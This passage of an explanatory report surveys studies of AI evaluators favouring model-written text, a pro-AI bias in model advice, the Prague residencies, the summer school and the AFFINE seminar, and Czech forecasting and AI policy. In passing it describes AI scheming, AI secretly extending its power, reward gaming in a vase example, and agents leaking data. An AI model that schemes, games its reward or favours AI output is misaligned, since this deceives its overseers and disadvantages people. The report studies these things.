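Later work supports the idea that models mistake style for substance. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how AI agents choose between software tools from the providers' own descriptions. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, gave verifiable claims no more weight than empty praise, and praise sometimes drew them towards tools that could not do the job.

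### A shared taste or favouritism towards oneself?

The 2024 version had the subtitle "Large Language Models Favor Their Own Generated Content". The published subtitle says only that models favour communications generated by language models. A reanalysis from October 2026 suggests the change was right.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the team's public records of 21,828 valid choices. The same five models wrote and chose text, giving 25 combinations for each kind of item. Żatuchin compared the average for the five combinations in which a model judges its own text with the average for the other twenty. Because every model appears equally often as writer and chooser, the difference isn't affected by one model writing especially attractive text or another choosing AI text especially often.

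On products, models chose the AI text 78.8% of the time when they had written it and 77.5% when another model had, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The difference was −1.0 points on abstracts, 5.4 on films and 1.9 for all three together. To test whether this could be chance, Żatuchin recalculated the combined difference for all 120 ways of pairing each writer with a chooser that counted as its "own" model. Seventeen of the 120 gave a difference at least as large, so the result could easily be due to chance.

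The test would have had a 97% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, but it could easily have missed a difference of two or three points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the answer matters to his business. Readers can repeat the calculations from the public data.

If models favour each other's text as well as their own, a seller who writes her own pitch is at a disadvantage whichever model the buyer uses, so the buyer can't fix the problem by switching to another company's AI. The seller can fix it by having almost any good model rewrite the pitch. If each model favoured only its own text, she would need to know which model the buyer used, and the company with the most popular model would gain an advantage over its rivals.

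Many studies can't distinguish a model's preference for its own writing from a taste for model-written text that models share. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), models chose CVs they had written over human ones 67% to 82% of the time, according to *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026). Either preference would produce this result, because the competing CV came from a person.

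### What newer models do

Pagan and colleagues, at the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, had eleven models write cover letters for ten jobs, with fifty candidates for each job. Nine of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letters, they largely agreed on which models wrote best. Gemini 3.5 Flash's letters scored 0.45 points above average, while letters by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

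With the CV present, self-preference was 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash and practically zero for Claude Haiku 4.5. Measurable features of the letters, above all how closely they matched the job advertisement, explained nearly all the differences between writers, which fits Yu's emphasis on style. Because models wrote all the letters, the study can't show whether these evaluators are biased against people.

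Comparisons that include human writing give mixed results:

- *LLM-REVal* (2025) had models, including GPT-5.5, review scientific papers, and they scored AI-written papers higher. Human annotators then compared the 15 pairs in which the models had favoured the AI paper most. They preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the AI paper in 33%. These were the pairs where a model's mistake was most likely, so the figures exaggerate the typical disagreement.
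- In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and AI stories about equally on most measures, while an AI judge strongly favoured the AI stories.
- *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found no such preference in literary passages. AI judges chose the AI version about half the time when they didn't know the author, and only about 40% of the time when a label correctly said that an AI had written it.

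The bias therefore didn't disappear with GPT-4, but it depends on the task. The last result suggests that models don't favour AI authors as such, since telling them about the author made them less favourable.

### Advice that favours AI

Language models also tend to recommend AI when asked for advice. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026), first posted in January, now covers eleven models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. The researchers asked for five recommendations on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest or what kind of company to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. This alone isn't evidence of bias, because AI may be a good recommendation and the researchers asked for the "top" or "most promising" options.

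Their salary test has a better standard of comparison, because predictions can be checked against actual pay. Models overestimated pay by 11% for AI jobs and 3.5% for closely matched other jobs. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the predicted salary by about 10%, although the real difference between the matched jobs was under 3%. Advice with this bias could draw students and investors towards AI even when models aren't choosing between human and machine-written text.

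### From single choices to markets

A small preference can have a large effect if an application has to pass several rounds. Suppose 1,600 equally good applications compete for a grant, half written by people and half by AI. In each round a model compares random pairs and keeps one application from each pair. When a human application is paired with an AI one, the model picks the AI one 60% of the time. The applications don't change between rounds.

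| Round | Applications left | Written by people | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 1 | 800 | 360 | 440 |
| 2 | 400 | 160 | 240 |
| 3 | 200 | 70 | 130 |

After three rounds, human-written applications make up 35% of those remaining, and an AI-written application has been almost twice as likely to survive as a human-written one. The example assumes that the model sees only the text and that nobody checks its choices. The effect can be much smaller when the model has more information. In the least favourable pairing that Pagan and colleagues tested, where evaluators saw both CV and letter, strong candidates used the weakest writing model and weaker candidates used one of the best. About two of every 25 strong candidates lost their places because of that difference.

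Laurito and colleagues foresee a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for a good model to get past other people's models. In their more speculative scenario, AI agents trade increasingly with one another and people gradually lose their place in the economy, which would be one route to the disempowerment that Kulveit and others describe. Competition could reduce the bias, since a firm whose AI keeps passing over better offers loses money. But in some economic models, discrimination survives because searching is costly or buyers are poorly informed.

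Evidence from real decisions is scarce, and the largest study found little favouritism. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairings of papers and reviews from machine-learning conferences. At one conference, reviewers who used AI scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The difference between these two gaps, 0.38 points, fell to about 0.10 when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, and that remainder could be chance. Reviewers who used AI were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

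Those human reviewers could overrule their AI, so the result doesn't rule out bias in fully automated selection. But none of these studies shows that people are already losing sales or jobs because they write without AI. The experiments support a narrower concern that automated choices between short texts, made with little other information, put people who write without AI at a disadvantage. That disadvantage may shrink as more of them start using it.

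## Residencies, summer schools and seminars

ACS is small, but hundreds of people have come to Prague and the Czech countryside for residencies, workshops and schools run by the same circle of organisers. Most stay between four days and three months. The organisers hope the visits will start collaborations and draw newcomers into serious research. Attendance figures are much easier to find than information about what participants did afterwards.

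### A season or a permanent group

In 2022 the team that had just run EAGxPrague tried a model it called a season. For about three months it would bring as many people, events and projects as it could to one city, and then everyone was free to leave. Local effective altruism groups, by contrast, usually belong to a city or a university and meet all year. Newcomers join a few at a time, so they pick up the group's habits from existing members.

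The website of the Prague Fall Season (2022) describes the season mainly as a way to coordinate. Large conferences in London and San Francisco already draw many people to one place, but they last only a few days. Visitors who would like to stay longer have no desk and don't know who else is staying. If someone announces the dates and provides desks, people can have the benefits of a hub for a few months and still live where they like. The organisers hoped that other cities would hold their own seasons, perhaps with a winter one in the Bay Area, and that people who constantly flew between hubs would fly less.

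The organisers counted about 20 people in Prague who worked full time in or with organisations they considered high-impact, and about 100 in the wider community. They wanted the autumn season to add 30 to 60 longer-term visitors on average.

Unlike a permanent group, a season has to recruit, house and introduce new people each time, and it loses much of what they learn about working together when they leave. A doctoral student who needs a supervisor for four years gets little from a ten-week programme. Cities can also end up competing. If Prague, Berlin and Boston each pay the same researchers to visit, donors spend more and the field gains little. That objection is weaker for people with no hub at home, who might otherwise work alone.

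The two models also depend on each other. Prague could hold a season at short notice because it already had a local group, which had shared rooms in a teahouse since 2016 and had outgrown them.

### The first season, autumn 2022

The organisers decided on the season in May 2022 and opened it in September. Its base was Fixed Point, a villa in Vinohrady, a district near the centre of Prague. According to Epistea's *Announcing the Prague community space* (2023), the house has five floors with up to 50 desks, a common room for 60 people, two large kitchens, a small gym, a nap room, a garden and a guesthouse with up to ten beds. The name refers to fixed-point theorems, which turn up in many of the fields its users study. (A fixed point of a function is a value that the function leaves unchanged.)

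The season centred on a residency of up to three months. Residents received a stipend, a desk, coaching, money for travel and housing, and a retreat outside Prague. Some arrived without a project and used the residency to find one. AI safety was only one of their subjects, alongside animal welfare, forecasting, pandemic preparedness and community building.

The Center for Applied Rationality attracted many of the other visitors with four workshops on reasoning, each lasting four and a half days. The programme also included a retreat for people who ran effective altruism groups in Eastern Europe.

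The published attendance figures differ. Epistea (2023) reports 25 long-term residents and over 300 international visitors, while its announcement about the house gives 350 visitors. In a 2023 talk in Berlin, Irena Kotíková reported 27 residents, about 150 tracked visitors, and 137 participants and 19 staff at the four workshops. If the 150 visitors did not include the workshop guests, her figures add up to 333, close to Epistea's total, but this is a guess, and some people probably belonged to more than one category. Epistea's written report is the safer source for both numbers. The difference of two residents could easily come from how the team counted people who left early or arrived late.

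The season was smaller than the number of visitors suggests. Kotíková put the average resident's stay at about nine weeks. Twenty-five stays of that length total about 225 weeks, or a little over four years of one person's time. Four people living in Prague all year would have given Epistea about as much time, but they would have met far fewer others.

Kotíková acknowledged that the team had started an organisation, a house and a programme at the same time, and that one of the three always got too little attention. It had also underestimated dull work such as invoices and reimbursements. Guests came from many countries and had no shared customs, so the team needed written rules for everything from cleaning to personal conflicts. She thought it had been lucky to avoid serious trouble without them. Residents wanted a clearer idea of what the organisers expected of them. She also found it hard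 to keep the house intellectually lively when people kept arriving and leaving. Even so, she defended the decision to open after four months of preparation, because the alternative was to wait another year and a half for something more polished.

### A narrower second season

In 2023 Epistea changed the season's focus to existential risk, rationality and epistemics, and ran it from September to December. Visitors now had to pay part of the house's running costs unless they qualified for help. The Prague Fall Season (2023) was open to short-term guests but had no money to support them. Epistea was still looking for funds for travel, housing and stipends when it announced the programme. Money for such projects had become scarcer since the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

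The new Epistea Residency lasted ten weeks, from 18 September to 25 November, and took teams of three to five people instead of individuals. Epistea first hoped for six to ten teams, or 18 to 50 people. It then settled on 20 to 30 participants in *New wind in rationality's sails* (2023), and shortly before the start the organisers expected 30. Each member had to work on the project for at least 20 hours a week, so people could keep a part-time job elsewhere. Each team would get an office, daily lunch and a mentor from its own field.

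The residency focused more on reasoning than on AI alignment. Epistea compared it to the alignment programmes MATS and PIBBSS, but said its own aim was to advance epistemics and applied rationality, which it considered important and neglected. It welcomed projects that also helped alignment, and some of its example projects would have done so. One was a way to use AI to assist with "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Another concerned a mathematical result on how programs that can read each other's code might cooperate.

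These changes address several of the complaints from 2022. Team members already know each other when they arrive, and a fixed project makes it clear what the organisers want from them. Each team had to deliver something tangible, such as a paper or a workshop, or at least reach a milestone. Epistea doesn't seem to have published a list of what the teams delivered, so it is unclear how many met this requirement or whether the narrower format worked better.

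Fixed Point made a similar change. Epistea had subsidised the house in 2022 and now sold memberships at €880 a month, a price based on running costs. The fee covered 24-hour access to a personal desk, lunch, snacks and meeting rooms. With all 50 desks rented at full price, the house would have brought in €44,000 a month, but Epistea offered discounts to students and people with irregular incomes. It was also seeking a long-term funder. In a comment on the announcement, a resident from 2022 wrote that they had since become a travelling researcher and that Fixed Point was the best office they had visited.

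Epistea promised to keep the house open throughout 2023. It is unclear whether Fixed Point continued after that or whether there was another Prague Fall Season. In March 2025, two of the people involved, Gajdova and Kulveit, announced EXP, an experimental summer workshop on collective cognition. Jiří Nádvorník and František Drahota, whom Epistea listed in 2023 as working on special projects, later helped run a month-long seminar in the countryside.

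### The summer school

The Human-Aligned AI Summer School has lasted longer than the seasons and focuses more closely on AI alignment. It was first held in 2018, had its fourth edition in 2024 and has run every year since. It lasts four days and is for doctoral students, machine-learning researchers, talented students and others who already understand how current AI systems work. The organisers teach general approaches and spend less time on the newest results.

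| Edition | Dates | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| First | August 2018 | Inferring human values from behaviour; theory of agents; limits on rationality; avoiding side effects |
| Fourth | 17–20 July 2024 | Training language models to behave well; testing them; examining their inner workings; alignment theory; systems of many agents |
| Fifth | 22–25 July 2025 | Technical alignment research; AI strategy, including gradual disempowerment; theories of agency and cooperation |
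| Sixth | 13–16 July 2026 | Old arguments for AI risk; how developers shape models after their initial training; ways to understand models; how models represent the world; alignment of complex systems |

In 2018 the lecturers mostly discussed an abstract machine that had a goal and planned how to reach it. *Human-Aligned AI Summer School*, one participant's account, explains that such a machine may misread the person it is trying to serve if it only watches her, because people don't act in order to teach. One proposed solution treats the two as partners in a game. Both score points when the person gets what she wants, but only she knows what that is. She then has a reason to show the machine her preferences, and the machine has a reason to let her switch it off, since her wanting to is evidence that it has made a mistake.

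The lectures on side effects covered a different failure. An AI might earn a reward for saving a vase that is about to break, and a penalty for leaving the world different from how it would have been without the AI. It could then collect the reward and smash the vase, because the vase would have broken anyway. Krakovna discussed a better penalty, which applies when an AI makes situations harder to reach than they would otherwise be, as breaking a vase does for every situation in which the vase is whole.

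By 2024, widely used AI systems were available to study. The Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2024) taught the methods companies use to train language models on people's judgements of their answers, and the shortcomings of those methods. It also covered what an AI should be aligned to when many people and many other AIs have a stake in what it does, which is the question ACS works on.

The 2025 Human-Aligned AI Summer School added gradual disempowerment to its programme six months after the paper on it appeared. The organisers especially wanted to reach people who were strong in mathematics or computer science but new to alignment. In late June, less than a month before the start, they still had places and some money to help with participants' travel costs.

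The sixth Human-Aligned AI Summer School (2026) proposed to revisit the classic arguments for AI risk and check each against a decade of evidence. One of these arguments concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while it pursues others. Another session was to cover what companies now do to a model after its initial training, including giving it a stable character and rewarding it for answers that a computer can check. The school would also look at evidence that capable systems come to represent the world in similar ways. If they do, researchers who learn to interpret one model may find it easier to interpret others.

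Two of the five subjects in 2026 overlapped heavily with ACS's research. The organisers included the psychology of language models among the ways to understand AI, and they planned a complex systems session on how people could align a whole civilisation after AGI. The school therefore gives ACS a regular audience for its ideas and a way to meet possible recruits. Kulveit, Gavenčiak, Gajdova and the researcher Vojta Kovařík issued the call for 2026 on 20 May, less than eight weeks before the start, and expected to fill most places by mid-June.

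The school publishes recordings of past lectures, so people can benefit from them without coming to Prague. The recordings also make its teaching easier to examine than the conversations at Fixed Point, though they do not show what participants learned.

### A month at Hostačov

AFFINE was meant to give participants much more time than a summer school allows. From 28 April to 28 May 2026, they stayed in a chateau at Hostačov, in the countryside east of Prague, and studied the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Mateusz Bagiński, the organiser responsible for research, had studied cognitive science and been a PIBBSS fellow.

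AFFINE's funding proposal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), describes a seminar for about 35 people. Participants would need no prior knowledge of AI safety. They would choose topics from a list, study each one until they could teach it, and then teach it to one another. The organisers wanted more people who could think about the whole problem, explain it to governments or start sensible organisations when money became available. They did not expect a month to produce promising research. A private donor funded the seminar in February 2026.

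The AFFINE seminar paid for food and lodging. So many people applied that Bagiński and Roberts, in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, invited others to take part from home.

The team thought existing programmes pushed newcomers towards the wrong problems. Most last a few months, and participants are expected to produce results by the end. The safest way to get results that fast is to answer a question that somebody has already defined. According to the organisers, nobody has yet defined the central questions about minds and goals well enough for this to work, so beginners spend their time on neighbouring problems that are easier to finish.

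Progress in AI made this seem more urgent to AFFINE. In the retrospective it published a month after the seminar, it noted that models were becoming very good at problems with a clear test of success, such as programming and technical mathematics. It expected them to remain worse at working out which questions to ask, so a shortage of people with this skill would slow progress. The seminar would lose much of its purpose if this prediction proved wrong and models soon learned to frame questions as well as they now answer them.

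### Can deep study produce alignment researchers?

The proposal set off an unusually detailed argument among alignment researchers. Johannes C. Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research, thought the plan contained no idea of what makes someone good at it. In his experience, students could read the literature without ever seriously trying to solve the problem. Some found a manageable question that didn't matter much. Others studied more mathematics, which was hard but gave them a clear next step. Mayer thought a good researcher notices her own confusion and keeps working on it even when there is no obvious next step, and he didn't expect the seminar to teach this.

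Bagiński answered that the organisers knew about these problems, and that study was a sensible first stage because learning what others have tried shows people which approaches fail and why. A fellowship lasting eleven more months was supposed to teach research skills to about ten of the participants, though he expected that most people would not acquire them even then. He thought those who didn't would still be useful, because even a partial understanding of the problem can help people improve public debate and waste less effort.

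Other researchers liked the idea but not all of the design:

- Richard Ngo wanted participants to leave with a sense that alignment was interesting. He thought telling them how hard it was would make them worse at finding promising directions. He also worried that by choosing good team players who wanted to save the world, the organisers might turn away some of the best scientists. An organiser who goes by plex replied that they wanted to exclude only recklessly disruptive or incurious people, and that they had room for odd geniuses.
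- Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who had worked on alignment for about seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected that learning to approach the problem would take several years. Without the longer fellowship, he warned, much of what people gained in a month might go to waste. He also suggested that someone who presented a basic question and explained why the obvious answers were unsatisfactory should get as much credit as someone with a result.
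- Linda Linsefors, an experienced organiser of the AI Safety Camp, objected to a plan to put people in fixed groups of three to five. If the aim was to spread knowledge, they should mix. Plex agreed with her.
- Lucius Bushnaq said that graduates of existing programmes often seemed not to have heard even the basic case for why alignment might be hard.

Mayer, Ngo, Linsefors and Bushnaq later served as mentors at the seminar, as did Kulveit. The organisers therefore included a critic of their method among the mentors. But this also means that much of the expert opinion on AFFINE comes from people who took part.

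Thirty participants came, with 19 mentors, some of whom stayed only briefly. The organisers told the participants that nobody would judge them on output, but they didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers really wanted and produce it. One participant recalled a compulsory meeting halfway through the month at which the organisers told everyone to stop putting so much effort into presentable results. The organisers concluded that they should have explained the aim plainly from the start. Epistea had heard a similar complaint from its residents in 2022.

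Much of this fits Mayer's diagnosis. Talented people with free time and no deadline still drifted towards work that looked productive. The organisers believe they eventually got participants to think about the whole problem, but admit they can't measure this. As evidence, they point to the number of whiteboards participants kept filling in the common rooms.

Peer teaching went better. Participants could use the seminar's app to list topics they were willing to explain, and the organisers report that people gained most of their knowledge from one another. They plan to schedule less next time and leave more hours for conversation. The organisers at first considered it a flaw in the programme that some participants wanted to work in policy or public communication. Several weeks later, these participants told them the seminar had been much more useful than events about AI governance, so AFFINE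 now intends to invite some people with these interests on purpose.

A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at 9.1 out of 10 on average. They gave 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. But people who enjoy a month in a chateau with clever company may well overestimate how much it changed their work, and one month is too soon to judge a long-term effect. The testimonials AFFINE quotes in a version of the retrospective have the same weakness, and none describes a disappointing month. One participant, Haru Kim, valued the chance to think about basic assumptions without having to produce anything at once.

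The year-long fellowship had not begun by early summer. In a later funding request, AFFINE still said it would like to start a longer fellowship. Its core team asked for two months of minimum-wage pay to prepare the next steps, including a second seminar in January. PIBBSS was interested in working with them. Benson-Tilsen's warning may therefore apply to the first group, who had the month of study without the year-long fellowship that was supposed to turn some of them into researchers.

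Hostačov also planned to host other visitors that summer. *An open residency* (2026), a working draft by Hostačov 59, proposed three weeks in July for people in AI safety, policy, philosophy and contemplative practice, timed so that they could go on to the summer school in Prague. It is unclear whether the residency took place.

### What the events cost

AFFINE needed at least $179,520 to prepare and run its month-long programme for about 35 people. An unconfirmed figure for the summer school is $115,000 for 120 people over four days. For comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund granted $72,827 for a two-day workshop in Japan, according to its grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The organiser, the AI safety company Conjecture, planned to invite around 40 people, half of them from outside Japan.

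| Event | Budget or grant | Planned participants | Days | Per person | Per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer school (unconfirmed) | $115,000 | 120 | 4 | $958 | $240 |
| Workshop in Japan | $72,827 | about 40 | 2 | $1,821 | $910 |
| AFFINE seminar | $179,520 | about 35 | 31 | $5,129 | $165 |

AFFINE was the most expensive of the three per person and the cheapest per day. Travel and preparation cost about the same however long people stay, so a long event spreads those costs over more days. If AFFINE spent exactly what it had planned, it spent $5,984 on each of its thirty participants, or $193 per person per day. AFFINE's figure includes staff, food and lodging, some of which the summer school's figure may leave out.

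For donors who want more alignment researchers, the cost of each additional researcher matters more than the cost per day. On these figures, AFFINE costs a little over five times as much per person as the school. If one in fifty people at the school became an alignment researcher because of it, each additional researcher would cost about $48,000. To match that, about one in nine AFFINE participants, or four out of 35, would have to become alignment researchers because of it. Nobody knows either rate. A month of close work with experienced researchers could plausibly be five times as effective as four days of lectures, but AFFINE may also attract people who would have become researchers anyway.

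The planned fellowship would have cost far more than the seminar. The full programme, including the seminar, had a budget of $1,616,120. About $1.44 million of that was for the fellowship, or $144,000 for each of roughly ten fellows, covering eleven months of stipends and support. The organisers' published estimates put the seminar alone at 44% of the full programme's benefit, and the seminar with a minimal $60,000 fellowship at 70%. By these estimates, the first $60,000 for the fellowship would do almost as much good as the remaining $1.4 million.

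Anton Makiievskyi, a commenter, found this confusing. Plex said the minimal version would support perhaps three to seven people on very small stipends at a residential centre for researchers in Blackpool, England, and would probably lose many of the best applicants. Plex also conceded that the estimate was too favourable to the cheap option.

### Evidence that the events work

Funders have often taken the benefits for granted. A Long-Term Future Fund manager, explaining a grant for a different retreat, wrote that retreats have a "strong track record" of getting people more involved in alignment research, especially if they meet professionals there, but gave no figures. The claim is plausible, since many people in the Prague cluster met through such events. However, people who attended a retreat and then lost interest are harder to find than those who stayed in the field, which may make retreats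 look more effective than they are.

To judge an event's impact, organisers would have to ask participants a year or two later what they were working on and whether other researchers had used their work. They would also need to know what similar people did without the event, because someone willing to spend a month on alignment theory is already far more likely than most to end up in the field. AFFINE had more applicants than it could house, so it could give some places by lottery to equally promising candidates and then follow everyone in the lottery, admitted or not.

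Small numbers would be a problem even then. If 10% of good applicants became alignment researchers without the seminar and 20% did so with it, there would be six researchers among thirty participants and three among thirty similar people who stayed at home, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a doubling, the organisers would need about 200 people in each group. AFFINE would have to run seven seminars of thirty people to reach that number. The summer school could reach it much sooner if it really takes 120 people a year.

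AFFINE tells participants not to rush to publish, so publications would also be a poor measure of the seminar's success. It could ask applicants to write about an open problem before the seminar and again a year later. Experienced researchers could then judge the essays without knowing which applicants had attended.

No one seems to have published a study like this about any of the Czech events. Epistea counted residents and visitors, the summer school keeps recordings, and AFFINE surveyed its participants after a month. The Long-Term Future Fund could have asked its many grantees for longer follow-ups, but its managers have decided to close it, as they explain in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Its successor for AI projects opened in August 2026, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated the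 new fund.

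## Czech Priorities and the Czech government's approach to AI

Czech politicians mostly treat AI as an economic opportunity that the country might miss. A much smaller group, including the researchers at ACS, thinks the state should also prepare for AI that people can't control or that slowly leaves them without influence. Czech Priorities (České priority), a Prague think tank with roots in effective altruism, seems well placed to connect the two groups because it has made forecasts for many ministries and public agencies, though mostly about other subjects.

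### Competitiveness and large risks

The largest parties in government and opposition both put competitiveness first. Prime Minister Andrej Babiš, who leads the party ANO, announced a new Government Council for AI on 9 November 2026. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026), he said that Europe had to be competitive and that the "bezpečnost" of AI was at stake too. The word can mean safety or security, and it is unclear which he meant. His industry minister, Karel Havlíček, wants companies and the state to use AI in their everyday work to make Czech industry more productive.

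The conservative party ODS, which led the previous government, criticises Babiš's cabinet for moving too slowly. In a resolution of its shadow cabinet, ODS (2026) argues that the country should prioritise using AI over regulating it. It wants the state to adopt the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, "in minimal form", with no extra national rules. Business groups agree. Lukáš Benzl, director of the Czech AI Association, wants the new council to remove obstacles to adoption. Milena Jabůrková of the Confederation of Industry argues in *Industry and Research in Central and Eastern Europe Speak with One Voice* that officials must write AI rules in close contact with the companies that use AI.

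Kačena (2026) lists several problems in *AI jako priorita vlády*, a presentation he gave as the government's AI commissioner: weak support for research, talented people leaving, dependence on foreign technology, and slow adoption of AI by companies and the state.

Karel Sál, by contrast, warns in *AI jako hrozba* ("AI as a threat", 2026) that advanced AI could come to pursue its own goals, secretly extend its power and endanger the existence of human society. He also worries about job losses, energy use and criminal use of AI. The Institute for Politics and Society, a think tank with ties to the governing party ANO, published the commentary. This suggests that the concern has at least reached people close to the party, though one commentary isn't party policy.

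iSTAR's *AI agenti jako nové regulatorní a bezpečnostní riziko* (2026) points out that AI agents, which work without much supervision, can act on an error that an ordinary chatbot would only put in writing, for example by sending out confidential information or overwriting an official record.

A government can promote AI and prepare for its dangers at the same time, but the two positions conflict over particular plans. ODS wants AI agents to help handle building permits, taxes and benefits, and expects shorter waiting times within two years. To Kulveit and colleagues, a ministry that hands its casework to software is taking one of the steps by which people lose influence, even if the software works well, so they propose human oversight of important decisions.

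### How Czech Priorities works

Members of the local effective altruism group founded Czech Priorities (České priority) in 2018 as a separate non-governmental organisation to promote the use of good evidence in policy. Early on, it planned to spend two years ranking solutions to Czech social problems with the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that compares policies by their costs and benefits. The organisation wanted the most effective programmes to get more money from public funds and foundations.

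A ranking like this works best for problems with plenty of data, such as school dropout or preventable disease. It works poorly for a disaster that has never happened, because the result depends almost entirely on a guessed probability. It is therefore of little use to effective altruists who worry about existential risk.

Forecasting became the organisation's speciality during the pandemic, when its staff noticed how few reliable predictions the government had. In 2021 it ran a tournament called OPTIONS, paid for by the Technology Agency of the Czech Republic, a state research funder. Czech Priorities' *Czech forecasting project summary* (2022) reports that 848 people registered, 534 passed a compulsory 90-minute training session, and 238 finished all four rounds. They made more than 10,000 forecasts on 24 short-term questions that the organisers had drafted with help from public bodies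 such as the national cybersecurity agency.

The thirty most accurate forecasters won between $100 and $1,500 each. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

(forecast probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The rule punishes false confidence heavily, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they really believe. The tournament also gave Czech Priorities a team of 60 proven forecasters to call on later.

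A second tournament, FORPOL, ran from October 2022 to March 2023 with money from the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund. This time, sixteen public institutions and ministerial departments helped choose nearly all the 54 questions. Czech Priorities' *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes the procedure. Staff first met officials several times to find out what the officials needed. Forecasters then spent three weeks on two to four questions about each topic. Finally, the officials received a written report with the predictions and the reasons behind them, followed by a meeting about how to use it. Czech Priorities sometimes also drafted emails that officials could use to share the results with colleagues.

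Czech Priorities also advises on other ways of thinking about the future. For a government project on global trends, it had forecasters predict what a panel of experts would conclude, and the experts could then read the forecasters' arguments. According to Czech Priorities, the resulting 2021 study is now a basis for the national strategy for funding research and innovation. During Petr Pavel's successful campaign for president, the organization's staff talked with him about using such methods to identify national risks. Pavel stayed interested, but the talks have not yet led to a policy.

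### A forecast about refugees

Czech Priorities' forecast of refugee arrivals from Ukraine is the clearest case of a forecast that reached ministries, though no ministry had asked for it. When Russia invaded in February 2022, widely circulated estimates were that tens of thousands of refugees would reach the Czech Republic by the end of the year. Czech Priorities asked its own forecasters and turned their answers into two scenarios, with 300,000 and 500,000 arrivals. More than 430,000 people came.

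Even the highest estimate in the tens of thousands would have been less than a quarter of the actual number. An official who planned for the lower scenario would have prepared for about 130,000 people too few, and one who planned for the higher scenario would have prepared for up to 70,000 too many. Both errors are large, but either plan would have been much closer to the need than one based on tens of thousands.

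Czech Priorities used the scenarios in a study with PAQ Research, a Czech social research organisation, on how to integrate the refugees. Several ministries used the study when they created support programmes for housing, education and employment. The Ministry of Regional Development later chose accommodation for Ukrainian refugees as its topic in FORPOL.

This account comes from Czech Priorities itself, which doesn't identify a budget or a number of school places that the forecast changed. More than 300,000 refugees had already registered by late spring, so the scenarios were most useful to officials who saw them in the first weeks of the war.

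FORPOL did start from officials' questions, but its effects are harder to find. *Forecasting for Policy (FORPOL)* (2023), Czech Priorities' account of the main lessons, reports that a "handful" of partners acted on the project's reports. In one case, the Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had asked for forecasts about people in debt. About 6% of the population had debts in arrears, and the state was redesigning debt relief under strong lobbying and with too few staff. In another case, the Slovak finance ministry wanted probabilities for unusual developments in the European economy, to check its own judgement.

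Other partners said they had used the forecasts, but Czech Priorities had seen no evidence of it. Even among promising contacts, only about a quarter followed the process to the end. The organisation advises others not to expect large measurable effects, because a major policy depends on too many inputs to be traced to one forecast. This is a fair point, but it means outsiders cannot verify much of the benefit.

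### Little work on AI

Czech Priorities appears to have published very little on AI. AI was not among the fifteen topics it listed during FORPOL, though the digitisation of society, the labour market and the future of industry come close. More recently, its forecasters have worked on foreign policy. Its *Future scenarios concerning the Russian Federation* (2025) asks, for example, whether Ukraine will join the European Union before 2031.

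The number of people active each week in FORPOL fell from about 160 to 40, and the organisers partly blamed complex and long-term questions, which give forecasters no quick feedback. This suggests that a tournament about AI risk would be difficult, because questions such as whether people will lose influence to AI over several decades are also complex and long-term. Forecasters could more easily predict nearer events that bear on this question, such as how many benefit claims a ministry will decide without a human official in three years' time.

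### What researchers have told the state

The best-known contact between the Prague alignment researchers and the Czech state was over the COVID-19 pandemic rather than AI. Kulveit advised the government and helped to found the modelling project Epidemic Forecasting. He, Gavenčiak and Leech also co-wrote a study in *Science* that estimated which restrictions had slowed the first wave in 41 countries. It found that closing schools and universities and limiting gatherings to ten people or fewer had large effects, while adding a stay-at-home order to other measures had little further effect.

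Those findings were useful to any government choosing between restrictions. It is unclear whether the Czech government adopted or dropped any measure because of Kulveit's advice, but officials were willing to listen to him in an emergency, on a subject where he could offer numbers within weeks.

There seems to be no public record of ACS formally advising the Czech government on AI. *Etické a odpovědné využívání AI ve veřejné správě* (2026), the guide for officials published by the Office of the Government (Úřad vlády ČR), lists contributors from ministries, regulators, the association prg.ai and the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, where Jedlička works. It lists neither ACS nor Czech Priorities. Private conversations may well have taken place, but outsiders cannot judge their effect.

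### Strategies, a commissioner and a council

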